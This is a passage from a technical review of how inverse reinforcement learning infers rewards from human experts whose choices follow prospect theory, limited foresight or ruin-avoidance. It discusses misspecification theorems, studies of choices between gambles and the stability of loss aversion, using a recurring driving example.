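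When the observer knew the bias exactly, most biases made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, because the expert's behaviour varied more with the reward. Prospect bias was the only one that never helped. The bias most like probability weighting, which Chan and colleagues call the illusion of control, raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. If n is below 1, rare events gain weight and likely ones lose it. This bias was among the most helpful with n = 0.1, but that is an extreme distortion. In a gamble with two outcomes, an n of about 0.66 already turns a probability of 0.1 into 0.19, the value given by the 1992 weighting formula.

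### How much error the theory allows

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which wrong assumptions about the expert still let a learner with unlimited data infer an acceptable reward. They use two standards for an acceptable reward: the weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

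A learner that uses the risk-neutral softmax rule meets the weaker standard exactly when the real expert takes every action with positive probability and most often takes the one with the highest expected return. It meets the stricter standard only if the value of η is its only mistake. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error in that assumption.

A CPT expert violates the weaker condition whenever prospect theory reverses a preference. At a 1% risk, the driver in the example most often takes the main road even when it is 3 minutes slower, although the average delay on the short cut is only 1 minute. In tasks where CPT and expected return give the same best action in every state, risk-neutral IRL still finds a reward whose optimal policies are correct.

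Skalse and Abate also consider any model that would find a reward equivalent to the true one if the model were correct. They prove that such a model tolerates an expert only if it could produce that expert's behaviour from a reward equivalent to the true one. The risk-neutral model can reproduce the driver's behaviour at a 1% risk, but only from a reward with the wrong crash cost, so it fails this test. The same test applies to a learner that wrongly assumes CPT, though they leave the analysis of prospect theory to future work.

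*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the learned and true rewards rank all policies identically. For the standard models of the expert, even the slightest mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce an error of about 0.5.

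If a learner is wrong about the chance of a crash by one percentage point, two reward functions that it can't tell apart can differ in average value by any amount. Suppose the learner believes the chance is 5%, and the second reward function adds 1 to the reward for arriving safely and −19 to the reward for crashing. The additions average 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the learner can't distinguish the two functions. If the true chance is 6%, the additions average −0.2. Multiplying them by 100 changes that average to −20, while the average at 5% remains 0.

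Probability weighting resembles a mistake of this kind, since the driver acts as if a 1% risk were 4%. The comparison is inexact because CPT's decision weights also depend on how the reward ranks the outcomes. The theorem also describes the worst case. Limiting the reward to a few features with bounded weights rules out the most extreme examples, and Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions like this to avoid their negative results.

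A small error in the expert's policy can provably mean a large error in the reward. If a reward barely favours one action, both it and its negative lead to nearly random choices, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse which action the learned reward favours. The low policy errors in the grid-world tests of loss aversion would therefore be weak evidence about an unknown reward.

A wrong η does no harm in the standard softmax model, because the learner compensates by rescaling the reward. For a CPT expert with unequal α and β, rescaling also shifts the balance between gains and losses, so a wrong η can distort the reward or λ.

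Learning the expert's biases from data, instead of assuming them, has proved difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two attempts. Shah and colleagues learned the biases and the reward in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of biases and reward always has useless solutions available, such as a perfectly rational expert who wanted to do exactly what they did.

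### Caution near a state with no way out

An expert can also appear to follow prospect theory when it doesn't. Coherent risk measures, the family that includes Singh and colleagues' model, could instead explain its caution. Other explanations require no special attitude to risk.

Suppose a risk-neutral expert expects to earn 50 in the future if it stays solvent, but losing 10 now would bankrupt it. It can take a gamble with an even chance of winning G or losing 10. Refusing is worth 50, and accepting is worth ½(G + 50) − ½·10, so the expert accepts only if G is at least 60. An observer who sees only the gamble would estimate the expert's loss aversion, λ, at 6. Once the expert has saved enough to survive the loss, it accepts any G of at least 10, and the estimate falls to 1.

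*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* studies this effect across 495 versions of a simple task. The state is the agent's distance from a catastrophe it can never leave. In one version, a safe action always gains 1, while a risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, yet the agent chooses the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would take it there.

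In another version, both actions lose on average. The safe action loses 16, and the risky one wins 30 with probability 0.4 or loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent now takes the risky action in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, because the safe action would lead directly to it and a win would postpone it. The same risk-neutral agent therefore avoids risk when things are improving and takes risks when they are getting worse, much like people facing likely gains and likely losses.

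Two other resemblances are weaker. The paper measures loss sensitivity by comparing the drop in V after a losing step with the rise after a winning one. In the first version, this ratio settles at about 2.23 far from the catastrophe, very close to the 1992 estimate of λ. But V is almost flat there, so the immediate win or loss decides the choice, and the agent takes the risky action. An observer would see no loss aversion in those states. The paper warns against reading the ratio as the psychological λ.

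In the improving version, the curve of V against the state is also S-shaped, like the subjective value function. In prospect theory, the part of the value function that curves upwards makes people seek risks. This agent avoids risks where its curve bends upwards, and in the worsening version it takes risks even though its curve never bends upwards.

The agent in this model shows no probability weighting, and its choices don't depend on framing or a reference point. The model also doesn't cover the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. An observer could therefore use the common ratio problem to test whether the expert distorts probabilities. The observer could also give the expert more savings. Caution caused by the threat of ruin should then fade, while someone who measures gains and losses from their current wealth should stay loss-averse.

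The paper fits no human data, so it shows a possible cause of such behaviour but not how common that cause is. The possibility matters for driving because a crash ends the journey as well as causing damage. If the observer's model lets the car drive on after a crash, the learned crash penalty or λ has to be larger to account for what the driver would lose when the journey ends.

### Short foresight

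An expert who plans only a few steps ahead can also look loss-averse. Suppose someone refuses to pay 10 now for a certain 30 three steps later. An observer who assumes full foresight and applies loss aversion at every step would infer a λ above 3, even though no risk is involved. But the person may not have looked that far ahead. If the 30 came after only one step, a short-sighted person would accept, while someone with a λ above 3 would still refuse.

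Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built limited foresight into IRL by learning one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, plus a rough estimate of the reward after that, and a separate network weights the policies in each state. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. In held-out episodes, it predicted the exact action 64.7% of the time for the pedestrians and 71.8% for the drivers. The figures were 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training it to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

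These gains are large, but they are measured against a model that assumes full foresight, not one based on prospect theory. Kim and colleagues also report that their learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method. The wrong assumption about planning seems to have hurt the predictions more than the reward, although nobody knows these people's true rewards.

The effect on the reward can be much larger. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a short-sighted expert walks to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further away. A softmax learner then concludes that the distant reward is not much larger. In their driving simulation, however, an observer who knew about the short foresight learned more about the reward because of it. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible rewards, and the observer's log loss was 1.383,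 barely better than the 1.386 for knowing nothing. With a driver who planned three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690.

### Ten thousand choices

Both kinds of rival explanation concern tasks with several steps, but prospect theory also has rivals for the choices it was designed to explain, single choices between gambles with stated odds. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to find the best possible curves for each theory and tested those curves on about 1,000 pairs held back from training.

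| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
| prospect theory (1979 form), learned curves | 82.3% |
| mixture of two value curves and two weighting curves | 84.2% |
| network that sees both gambles, no theory | 84.8% |

Adding probability weighting to expected utility corrected only about nine predictions in every thousand. The learned weighting curve inflated smaller probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) did better than the 1979 version of the theory when data were scarce and slightly worse when they were plentiful. Still, none of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory, so it remains a reasonable first choice among simple models.

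The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. This is a problem for IRL because the softmax rule assigns each action a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. If people value an action differently when the alternatives change, a reward learned from one set of options may not transfer to another, whichever functions are used for v and w.

Some successful models explain people's choices differently. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), for example, combines a gamble's expected value with the results of a few mental simulations. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a version of CPT that allows for random choice. On 48 new problems with stated odds, the typical error in the predicted share of choices was about 10 percentage points for BEAST and 14 for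 CPT, though BEAST had the advantage of parameters fitted to a wider set of data. Peterson and colleagues later found that BEAST also fell behind their best network as the amount of data grew.

An expert who relies on mental samples would mislead a CPT learner. Suppose the expert imagines five outcomes of an action with a 5% risk of a crash. About 77% of the time, none of the five is a crash, so the expert ignores the risk. Otherwise, crashes make up at least a fifth of the sample, so the expert greatly exaggerates the risk. A CPT learner would have to explain this inconsistency with a low choice precision.

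### Is there a stable loss aversion to find?

Fitting or assuming a value of λ presupposes that people have a fairly constant one, which researchers dispute. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* summarises much of the case against it. Gal and Rucker (2018) collected evidence against a universal λ of 2. In experiments, Walasek and Stewart (2015) moved the estimate of λ from below 1 to well above 2 by changing how the gains on offer compared with the losses. Yechiam and Hochman (2013) argue that losses attract attention, which can affect choices without giving losses more weight.

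The best evidence for loss aversion is Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found a mean λ of almost 2. Peterson and colleagues' results also support it, since their network could learn any value curve and still learned one that differs between gains and losses.

These findings can be reconciled, since people can be loss-averse on average in the gambles that researchers usually offer without having the same λ in every task. Peterson and colleagues' mixture model fits this reading. It has two value curves, one loss-averse and one symmetric, and the best predictors of which one applies are the largest and smallest amounts on offer and how much the amounts vary.

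For IRL, the constancy of λ matters more than its average, because an error in λ causes an error in the learned reward. When a crash is the only possible loss, raising λ has the same effect on the driver's choices as raising the crash cost, so an observer who assumes λ = 2.25 for a driver without loss aversion will underestimate the cost. A car that plans with this reward alone, without the assumed loss aversion, will treat crashes as less than half as bad as the driver does.
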